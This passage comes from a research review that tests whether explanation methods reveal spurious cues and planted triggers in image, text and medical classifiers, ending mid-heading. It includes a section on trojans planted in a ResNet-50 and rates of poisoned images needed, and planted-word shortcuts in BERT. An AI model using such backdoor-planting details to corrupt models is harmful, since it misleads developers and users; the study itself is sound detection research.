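- **False alarm:** how closely the sound model's heatmap of a tagged X-ray resembles the faulty model's. A variant compares it with the ideal heatmap instead.

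For the tag on hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues report these averages:

| Measure | Desired | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

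All four methods highlighted a known tag fairly well. They did much worse with the blurred background, where the known-cue score was between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks.

The false alarms are a serious problem even for a visible tag. In the dog task, the plain gradient's heatmaps scored 0.76 against the ideal heatmap for the sound model and 0.71 for the faulty one. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in such a heatmap would have no reason to think that the model used it. Guided backpropagation had the best scores for a known tag and the worst for false alarms. This fits the earlier finding in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its heatmaps depend little on the model. A method that picks out sharp edges will highlight printed letters whether or not the model uses them.

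Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user supplies. When the concept was the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the reliance without raising false alarms for sound models, but it was less reliable for the blur. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. Influence functions had a similar limitation. They ranked tagged training X-rays highly if the test X-ray also had a tag, so the user had to choose a tagged test X-ray to detect the reliance.

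An extension of TCAV cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts, so users do not have to supply their own. In a trial on the planted cues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Whether a faulty model's heatmaps look different

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-cue scores that heatmaps of untagged images do not reveal the planted tag, but the scores support this for only one of the four methods, guided backpropagation. The conclusion requires the faulty and sound models to produce similar heatmaps on these images. Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Across the three tasks, guided backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored between 0.32 and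 0.42, which is only weak similarity by this scale.

The low scores do not show that the heatmaps would have helped a developer, either. Two sound models with different random starting weights may also produce only weakly similar heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind but do not report how similar the sound models' heatmaps were to each other, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference came from the tag. A developer also usually has only one model, with no sound model's heatmap to compare against.

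Their study of 200 people is better evidence about what a user would notice. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, in most cases with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious cues and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

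| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the informed users of TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating below the midpoint of 3. The other groups were neutral or favourable. This is fairly strong evidence that people who are not looking for a cue will rarely reject a model because of these explanations.

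But the explanations did somewhat affect people who had not been warned. Their median rating of the faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the faulty model's median was one point below the sound model's, so these explanations may have raised some doubt about the faulty model in particular. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both models equally, which suggests general distrust. People may also have lowered their ratings without identifying the cue.

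### A trained detector in place of a person

People might miss information that a heatmap contains. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the person with a classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether the explained model relies on a spurious cue. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% is no better than guessing.

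The researchers trained networks to recognise simple shapes in two collections of artificial images, one flat and one three-dimensional. The planted cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They then trained the detector on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each.

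| Explanation | Detector's accuracy, flat shapes | Detector's accuracy, three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Most surprisingly, the detector classified networks trained on three-dimensional shapes with at least 98% accuracy for all three cues, even from heatmaps that look unremarkable to a person. The images behind these heatmaps had no cue and belonged to classes the cue had never marked. For such images of flat shapes, the detector's accuracy was only 59% to 69%, depending on the cue.

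This helps address the missing comparison in the earlier study. The networks within each group had different starting weights, yet the detector could separate the sound networks from the faulty ones. Planting a cue must therefore have changed the heatmaps in ways that random variation between networks does not explain, at least for these simple images.

Cardozo and colleagues also show that the earlier similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a trial with made-up explanations, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure and pure noise scored 0.965. On the unknown-cue measure, the perfect heatmap scored 0.991 and noise scored 0.996. The images were small and simple, so the scores for X-rays may be more informative, but any score is hard to interpret without a noise score to compare it with.

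The experiment shows that explanations contain traces of a planted cue, but it gives no way to read those traces when the cue is unknown. The paper's subtitle, which states that some explanations "may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations", is therefore too generous. The detector learned from 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on the same cue it later had to detect. A developer who could assemble such a collection would already suspect the cue and could test for it directly. A detector that learned from squares and stripes and then recognised reliance on noise would be much better evidence for the subtitle's claim.

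### Leaving the network no alternative to the cue

A network may learn a planted cue and still use the core features. Its heatmap should then highlight both, and an experimenter who expects only the cue will wrongly mark the heatmap as a failure. A high spurious score does not rule this out, because a model might still use the bones to some extent even if adding a tag is enough to change most of its answers.

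In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that earlier benchmarks rested on mistaken assumptions about which features a network uses. One benchmark used photographs of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the label perfectly, on the assumption that a correct heatmap would show only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the background alone, but also on the animal alone. They raise a related objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which found some methods prone to highlighting unimportant features. Yang expected a scene classifier to use an object that went with the scene, although the scene alone was enough.

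The experimenters first randomise the labels. Each label stays the same with probability *r* and otherwise flips to the other class. At *r* = 0.5, the original image contains no information about the new label. The experimenters then add a cue, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A network that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time, so one that reaches 95% accuracy must be using it.

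One experiment tested five attribution methods using pairs of similar bird species and five planted cues: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, and changes in brightness and hue. Each cue altered only part of the image. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. For these, nearly all of the heatmap's total score should have fallen within the altered area, but none of the methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, but when the cue covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of the score there on average, compared with the 40% expected from a random heatmap.

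Several further results make heatmaps look unreliable for this purpose:

- As a network's accuracy rose during training, it must have relied more on the cue. Only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear and consistent increase.
- SHAP was better at finding watermarks when they were easier to see, although an explanation is most useful for cues that people would otherwise overlook.
- The methods often did better on images with a watermark than on those without one. A network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class, so the place where it would have been should also light up.

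Zhou and colleagues also varied *r*, so that the birds themselves became informative again. There is then no single correct heatmap, but Shapley values, the idea on which SHAP is based, give a lower limit for the cue's share. Let *A* be the accuracy a network can reach with the given information. For a nearly perfect network, *A*(cue) and *A*(both) are 1, *A*(neither) is 0.5, and *A*(bird) is at most *r*. The cue's value is the average gain from adding it to nothing and to the bird:

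Value of cue = ½[*A*(cue) − *A*(neither) + *A*(both) − *A*(bird)] ≥ ½(1.5 − *r*)

The values of the cue and the bird add up to *A*(both) − *A*(neither) = 0.5, so the cue's share is at least 1.5 − *r*. If 80% of labels stay the same (*r* = 0.8), the cue should get at least 70% of the score. SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values, followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other cues.

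### Planted words

Text offers a simpler test, because a method only has to rank the planted words above the others. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial words to film reviews and online comments. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single word:** one of two marker words gives the label.
- **Word in context:** a marker word gives the label only if a certain other word is also present.
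- **Ordered pair:** both marker words are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The second and third kinds imitate a natural shortcut. Classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which no single word is enough to indicate the label.

Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. On a test set in which only the planted words determined the label, every model trained with a shortcut was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the shortcut would have been hard to detect with an ordinary test.

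The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. For the two-word shortcuts, "the top" means the top two places.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient, by mean | 41% | 44% | 42% | 28% | 23% | 28% |
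| Gradient × input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

The first two rows differ only in how they combine gradients into one score per word. These networks represent a word as a list of numbers, and each number has its own gradient. The score can be the length of this list of gradients (the square root of the sum of squares) or its mean. Positive and negative values cancel out in the mean, which probably explains its poor results. For the ordered pair in online comments, a reader would find both planted words within the top 2 words on average using the length, but would need to read about 72 using the mean. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, working at the same time, used the mean and found single-word shortcuts in only 12% to 13% of cases.

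The best method for BERT was therefore among the worst for the LSTM on two-word shortcuts, while multiplying the gradient by the input worked well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. Each result comes from one training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A developer can't rely on a method's general reputation. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which the developer plants a known cue in a similar model and checks that the chosen method finds it. This is sensible, but finding a planted word is weak evidence that a method will find other kinds of cue. For example, word scores cannot clearly show the overlap rule that HANS exposed, because that cue is a relation between two sentences.

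### Models designed to be interpretable

The methods above explain a network after it has been trained, and their explanations may be wrong. An inherently interpretable model produces its explanation as a step in reaching its answer, so in theory the explanation should expose any spurious cue the model uses. The experiments with planted cues give this idea mixed support.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared both approaches on the task of recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added one of three artefacts to between 0% and 100% of the diseased patients' X-rays: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area that hid part of the image. The test images had the same artefact in the same proportion. As that proportion rose, both models' test scores improved, and they were almost perfect when every diseased patient's X-ray had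 the artefact.

The study used two models, an ordinary ResNet-50 explained with five methods and Attri-Net, which is inherently interpretable. For each disease, Attri-Net generates a map of the changes that would make the image look healthy or diseased, and a linear classifier predicts from this map whether the disease is present.

Sun and colleagues used only X-rays on which adding or removing the artefact changed the model's answer. They measured how much of the artefact lay in the explanation's highest-scoring 10% of pixels, and whether the explanation changed when the artefact appeared. SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP located the tag very well but the thin lines poorly, probably because it scores whole patches of the image. Attri-Net was more consistent, and in the example images with lines it was the only method whose explanation a person could read. Guided backpropagation highlighted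 the artefact about equally whether or not the model relied on it.

This is encouraging, but Attri-Net learned the shortcuts as readily as the ResNet-50 did, so its design made the fault easier to see without preventing it. Its maps also explain only Attri-Net, so a hospital that already has a ResNet-50 cannot use them to check that model. The study includes only one inherently interpretable model because a second type needed too much tuning.

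Zhou and colleagues tested text models designed to be interpretable. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Networks learned this rule with over 97% accuracy. Some used attention, which weights the words before combining them. Many researchers had treated these weights as a measure of importance. Over 11 training runs, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average, too small a difference to reveal the rule.

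Rationale models did much better. These models select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone. Most of them selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles correlated with the label in only one half of the review and were random in the other. The models then also selected many of the irrelevant articles, especially if they were trained with reinforcement learning. The selection shows which words the classifier saw, but not which of them affected its prediction.

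### Triggers absent from ordinary data

Every method described so far needs inputs to explain, and works best if some of them contain the cue. Casper and colleagues set a harder problem by planting trojans, rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when the input contains a particular trigger. Unlike a shortcut, a trojan does not improve the network's performance on ordinary test data.

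They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Type of trigger | Example | Share of images that triggered the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four small patches | A smiley emoji makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Four visual styles | The texture of elephant skin makes any picture an "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Four natural objects | A fork in the picture makes it a "cicada" | 31–43% |

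The network learned each patch or style from about one altered image in 3,000, and each natural object from about one relabelled image in 1,500. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 points.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers one area at a time and records how the output changes, beat the edge detector consistently on both networks tested. Five other tools did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

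Five of the six methods that alter the input beat the edge detector on average, but only one of the ten that use gradients did, the plain gradient. SHAP, the best method for finished image networks in two of the other studies, also alters the input and observes the output. For planted visual cues, these black-box methods therefore have a better record than gradient-based ones. The comparison is strict, however, because a heatmap that highlighted only the smiley's eyes would match the patch poorly but might be enough for a person to notice the smiley.

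### Synthesising inputs from the network

Feature synthesis does not need images that contain the trigger. In its basic form, the user starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the network's score for a class. If the network has learned to associate a smiley with the class "bullfrog", the image made for that class may resemble a smiley.

Casper and colleagues compared nine such methods. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which creates an image that strongly activates the neuron for a chosen class or neurons inside the network. TABOR, a tool from computer security, tries to reconstruct a small trigger. Another method optimises a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into other pictures. Two more make such patches with an image generator, which keeps them closer to recognisable objects. The ninth, SNAFUE, takes generated patches and searches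 265,457 natural pictures for those that produce similar activations in the network.

The judges were 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 who saw the results of all nine. For each trojan, they looked at the synthesised images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The generator-based methods, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualisation did best, but no single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. TABOR and two of the visualisation methods showed little sign of success, and no method worked for the visual styles. Showing all the images together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

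Images based on inner neurons were less helpful than images based on the neuron for the class. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and each neuron also responds to irrelevant things.

The task was easier than a real search in two ways. The researchers knew which class each trojan affected, whereas a developer might have to examine all 1,000 classes. People also only had to recognise the trigger in a list, rather than name it unprompted. But the methods received no examples of the trigger, so any success above chance relied on information from the network itself.

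SNAFUE also found failures that nobody had planted. Pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope made an ordinary ResNet-18 classify the image as "carton", and pasting a young child onto a tandem bicycle made it classify the image as "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute both failures to biases in the training data. They ran 5,000 searches between classes that the network tended to confuse, excluding pictures that it already associated closely with the target class. In 963 of the searches, the best natural picture changed the classification to the target class on at least half of the images. These results are good evidence that synthesis can suggest unsuspected cues, and pasting the picture into new images tests each suggestion immediately.

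### Grouping activations

Planted cues can also test methods that describe a network's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders have been tested this way on Marks and colleagues' classifier of professional biographies, which learned gender from deliberately unbalanced data. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) used a simpler cue. They trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, giving cats a red patch and dogs a blue one 90% of the time. The network was 96.5% accurate on similar test images but only 54% accurate when the patch colours were random.

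Their method clusters the network's activations at several layers. It then describes each image by the sequence of clusters it passes through, called its path. Of 10,000 images, all but three followed one of three paths:

| Images on the path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue in 4,576 |
| 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red in 4,567 |
| 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

Anyone who viewed the images on each path would notice the patches. The paths follow the colour even more closely than the animal, as one would expect if the network used the colour. But this was an easy case, because the network used almost nothing else and the cue was a block of solid colour. A fainter cue might not get its own path. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also knew the cue when they chose the number of clusters.

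Li and colleagues' 130 image models cover a much wider range of dependencies, but none that a network had learned in training.

### How planted cues differ from natural ones

Planted cues are often stronger than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues kept only faulty models in which the cue changed more than 85% of answers. By contrast, the aeroplane classifier that used borders of plain sky relied mainly on other evidence, and religion changed loan decisions by only 3.7 percentage points. A method that finds a dominant cue may easily miss weaker ones like these.

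Planted shortcuts are also often simpler than real ones. Bastings and colleagues planted words that never appeared in the original texts, so nothing else in the data could be confused with them. Most experiments also plant one cue at a time, while a real model may use several interchangeable cues, a case that SAIA handled badly.

For these reasons, a method's failure on a planted cue is more informative than its success. If it cannot find a hospital tag that determines nearly every answer, it is unlikely to find one with a slight influence. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so real debugging may be much harder than finding trojans.

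Experimenters choose some planted cues, such as blur or a change of visual style, because they expect them to be difficult to detect. Nobody knows what share of natural shortcuts resemble a blurred background and what share resemble a tag, so an average score over planted cues cannot be used to estimate the chance of finding a natural one.

### The targeted test behind the right answer

In all these experiments, a targeted test or something close to it established whether the model relied on the shortcut. The spurious score is the flip rate on clean images from other classes, counting only switches to the cue's class. Sun and colleagues used only X-rays on which the artefact changed the model's prediction, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the patch colours. Zhou and colleagues needed only the model's accuracy on their modified data, which is also a black-box measurement.

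These experiments cannot show that an explanation method beats a targeted test on a known cue, because the test defines what counts as correct. Unknown cues matter more, but few of the experiments test them with people. The closest are those in which participants received no warning about spurious cues, and those in which they had to recognise a trigger from synthesised images.

The need to test whether a network uses a planted cue also limits which cues experimenters can plant. They can add a tag to an X-ray, but they cannot easily add the signs of a patient's age without changing anything else. They could select training X-rays so that age correlates with disease, but they would then struggle to confirm that the network uses age rather than something else that correlates with it. Most of the evidence therefore concerns cues that someone can paste, insert or filter into an input, which are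 also the easiest cues to build targeted tests for.

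## Real systems examined by both routes

Researchers studying a real system do not know the spurious cue in advance, as they do when they plant one in an experiment. They have to notice that something is wrong, identify the cue responsible and measure how much it matters, and they have often used a different method for each step. Many of the best-documented cases come from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's results between hospitals. An external test set, which contains data from a hospital that supplied no training data, works as a rough targeted test because the original hospital's tags and scanners should no longer predict the disease.

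Most of these studies report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Hospitals and scanners

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each original source separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

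On the mixed test set, a model could reach 0.861 without using any information from the lungs, just by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. This rule can't distinguish between patients within one hospital, which may explain why the scores were lower on the separate sources.

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the sources:

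| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the mixed test set. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the experiment is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital of origin.

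Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia detector, to recognise the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The heatmaps show that the token was available as a cue, but they don't show that the pneumonia detector used it, although people often retell the study that way. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

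Training and testing at one hospital does not remove the problem. Another network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The researchers realised only after looking through the images that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one set of images had inverted colours.

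Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured this kind of dependence by matching patients. Their model detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They kept the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture and compared them with about as many that did not, which they selected in four ways:

| How they selected X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
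|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, priority and other hospital records | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have missed the problem.

The image features help explain the result. The model used ten numbers that summarised the output of a network trained on everyday photographs, rather than features learned from the X-rays, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. This design made scanner information easy to use and thin fracture lines hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained fully on X-rays. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the matching test to another team's model, which zoomed in on the hip joint at higher resolution,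 its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer records to match on for that model.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks from the published descriptions. They eventually examined hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

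As in the original developers' data, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positives came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negatives came from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between these sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from the same sources but only 0.70 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images had a similar drop, from 0.992 on new Spanish images to 0.76 on the first dataset, even though all the Spanish images came from one region. Performance also fell for simpler networks, and for the original networks when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

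These drops suggested shortcuts but did not show which ones. DeGrave and colleagues therefore made heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the shoulders, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side.

They also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator altered the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but often altered the markers and borders too. The COVID-19 networks reliably gave the opposite answer for the altered images. This shows that the alterations together were enough to change the answer, but not which of them mattered.

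Editing one feature at a time gave clearer evidence. In one example, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative patient. It fell only from 99.995% to 98.8% for the positive patient, so the network must have had other evidence for that prediction. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the score.

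The external test gave the first sign of a problem and a rough measure of its overall effect on performance. The heatmaps and generated images suggested cues the model might be using, and the edits confirmed two of them. Nobody measured how much each cue contributed to the drop in AUC.

Researchers can also look for available shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness, and checks whether that property predicts the diagnosis. Sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A heatmap would probably miss these properties because they affect the whole image. However, the test does not show whether a particular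 model uses them.

### When a model encodes a cue but may not use it

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test for whether a medical network misuses the information it encodes about a patient's age or race. They began with networks that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The networks' internal activations contained some information about age, and their error rates differed between age groups.

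To test whether the network treated age groups unequally because it represented age, Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of it, rewarding some for representing age and penalising others for it. If the network uses age as a shortcut, versions that represent age more strongly should also treat age groups less equally.

Finding that a network represents age is a poor guide to whether it misuses age. On the original data, the rank correlation between how well the network represented age and how much its performance varied with age was 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers selected the training data so that patients with effusion were 11 years older on average than the others, and it was not significant when they balanced the ages. Among versions of the network that represented age about equally well, performance differed by 47% per decade of age after training on the biased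 data, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

The method also found that race influenced the fairness of a model that detects enlarged hearts. A skin-disease model represented age strongly and did worse on acne in older patients, who get it far less often than young people. Brown and colleagues found no significant link between the model's representation of age and its unequal performance, and they conclude that a shortcut does not explain the inequality. However, the correlation was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they had counted as a shortcut for effusion, which weakens their conclusion.

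Bender and colleagues cite evidence that pathology foundation models encode differences between scanners and between laboratories' slide preparation, and that this can seriously harm diagnosis. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical image embeddings, also cites models that relied on where a slide came from. Whether a diagnostic model built on a foundation model's embedding uses the hospital of origin depends partly on the diagnostic model's own training data.

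Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, records which hospital supplied each slide, so researchers can use it to test whether a model relies on signs of the hospital to predict cancer. They can select training images in which the hospital predicts cancer, then test the model on images in which it does not. Bender and colleagues used subsets of this kind to study methods for correcting models.

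### Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from silence

Tests alone have sometimes revealed an unsuspected cue. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, studied the Pitt corpus, a widely used set of recordings in which people with and without the disease describe a picture. A speech network classified the recordings with 97.2% accuracy, an unusually good result that made Liu and colleagues suspicious. The network reached only about 80% on two sets of recordings from the same corpus that other researchers had cleaned of noise, and 81% on a Mandarin dataset.

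They then trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It still identified which participants had Alzheimer's disease with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may speak differently to someone with dementia, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the datasets.

Finally, they joined together the silent parts of each recording and trained networks on those. They repeated the experiments after removing steady background noise and equalising the volume:

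| Accuracy | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

Silence was more informative than speech in the original Pitt recordings, apparently because the recording conditions differed between the two groups. Cleaning barely changed the Mandarin results, which serve as a control, so it probably did not remove the useful signs of the disease. The networks trained on silence show only that the noise was enough for a diagnosis. The test on interviewers' voices is better evidence that a network trained on speech used the noise.

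Liu and colleagues did not need to examine the network's internals, but they became suspicious only because comparable datasets existed. With the Pitt corpus alone, the 97.2% result might have looked like progress.

### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

One cue in ImageNet was studied in the opposite order, first with heatmaps and then with a large test. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2022; preprint 2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues applied SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, to ImageNet. The cues they found included a watermark in Chinese characters on many pictures of cartons.

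Li, Evtimov and colleagues then built a targeted test for this cue, ImageNet-W, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). They added a transparent watermark to the ordinary ImageNet test images and found that it affected nearly every modern vision model they tried. They present this as their own discovery, although Anders and colleagues had identified the cue earlier. The new finding was that the problem was so widespread.

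An increase in "carton" answers on watermarked images is better evidence of reliance on the watermark than a drop in accuracy is, because the watermark also covers part of the object, which can itself lower accuracy.

### False alarms on construction sites

In these cases, researchers mostly used a model's internals to suggest a cue. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, instead used them to investigate a failure that tests had already shown. Vision-language models often report that a worker is in danger from an excavator that is a safe distance away. The model might fail to see the worker or the machine, fail to judge the distance, or judge it correctly but answer "hazard" whenever both are present.

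Zhou made about 350 pairs of images by pasting the same worker near the excavator and far from it. A third version of each scene had no worker. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, two fairly small models with public weights:

| Share of images labelled hazardous | No worker | Worker far away | Worker nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11% | 76% | 85% |
| InternVL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

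Adding a distant worker to the image raised Qwen's hazard score 2.4 times as much as subsequently moving that worker next to the machine. The ratio for InternVL was 3.2, although its answer never changed. Some increase is reasonable, because the machine can only hit someone who is present, but a distant worker should not be enough for an alarm. Qwen labelled 66% of images hazardous even in the quarter with the most distant workers.

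For the internal analysis, Zhou trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell near from far using the models' activations. On scenes not used to train the probe, its AUC was 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own hazard scores. The models therefore contained more information about distance than their answers reflected. A black-box test could not have shown this, because a model that cannot judge distance may give the same answers as one that can but does not use it.

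Zhou also tried to locate the fault. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. Switching off the eight heads most closely associated with distance reduced the difference between near and far scores by about 11% but did not reduce false alarms. Zhou found no other small group of heads, and no single neuron, that was responsible.

One intervention did help Qwen. Zhou shifted its activations away from "hazard" only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then correctly cleared 58% of safe images, compared with 36% for an ordinary threshold change that detected the same share of hazards. The intervention did not change InternVL's answers.

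Zhou concludes that false alarms come mainly from how the models reach a decision, and that better vision is unlikely to help. The evidence supports this for the edited images but not for ordinary photographs. On 140 unedited photographs that all contained a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 hazardous scenes but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe ones. The distance probe did barely better than guessing here, with an AUC of 0.52. The probe may have failed because real scenes are more varied, or Qwen may not represent the distance well in them, in which case better vision might help.

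### Explanation or validation in medicine

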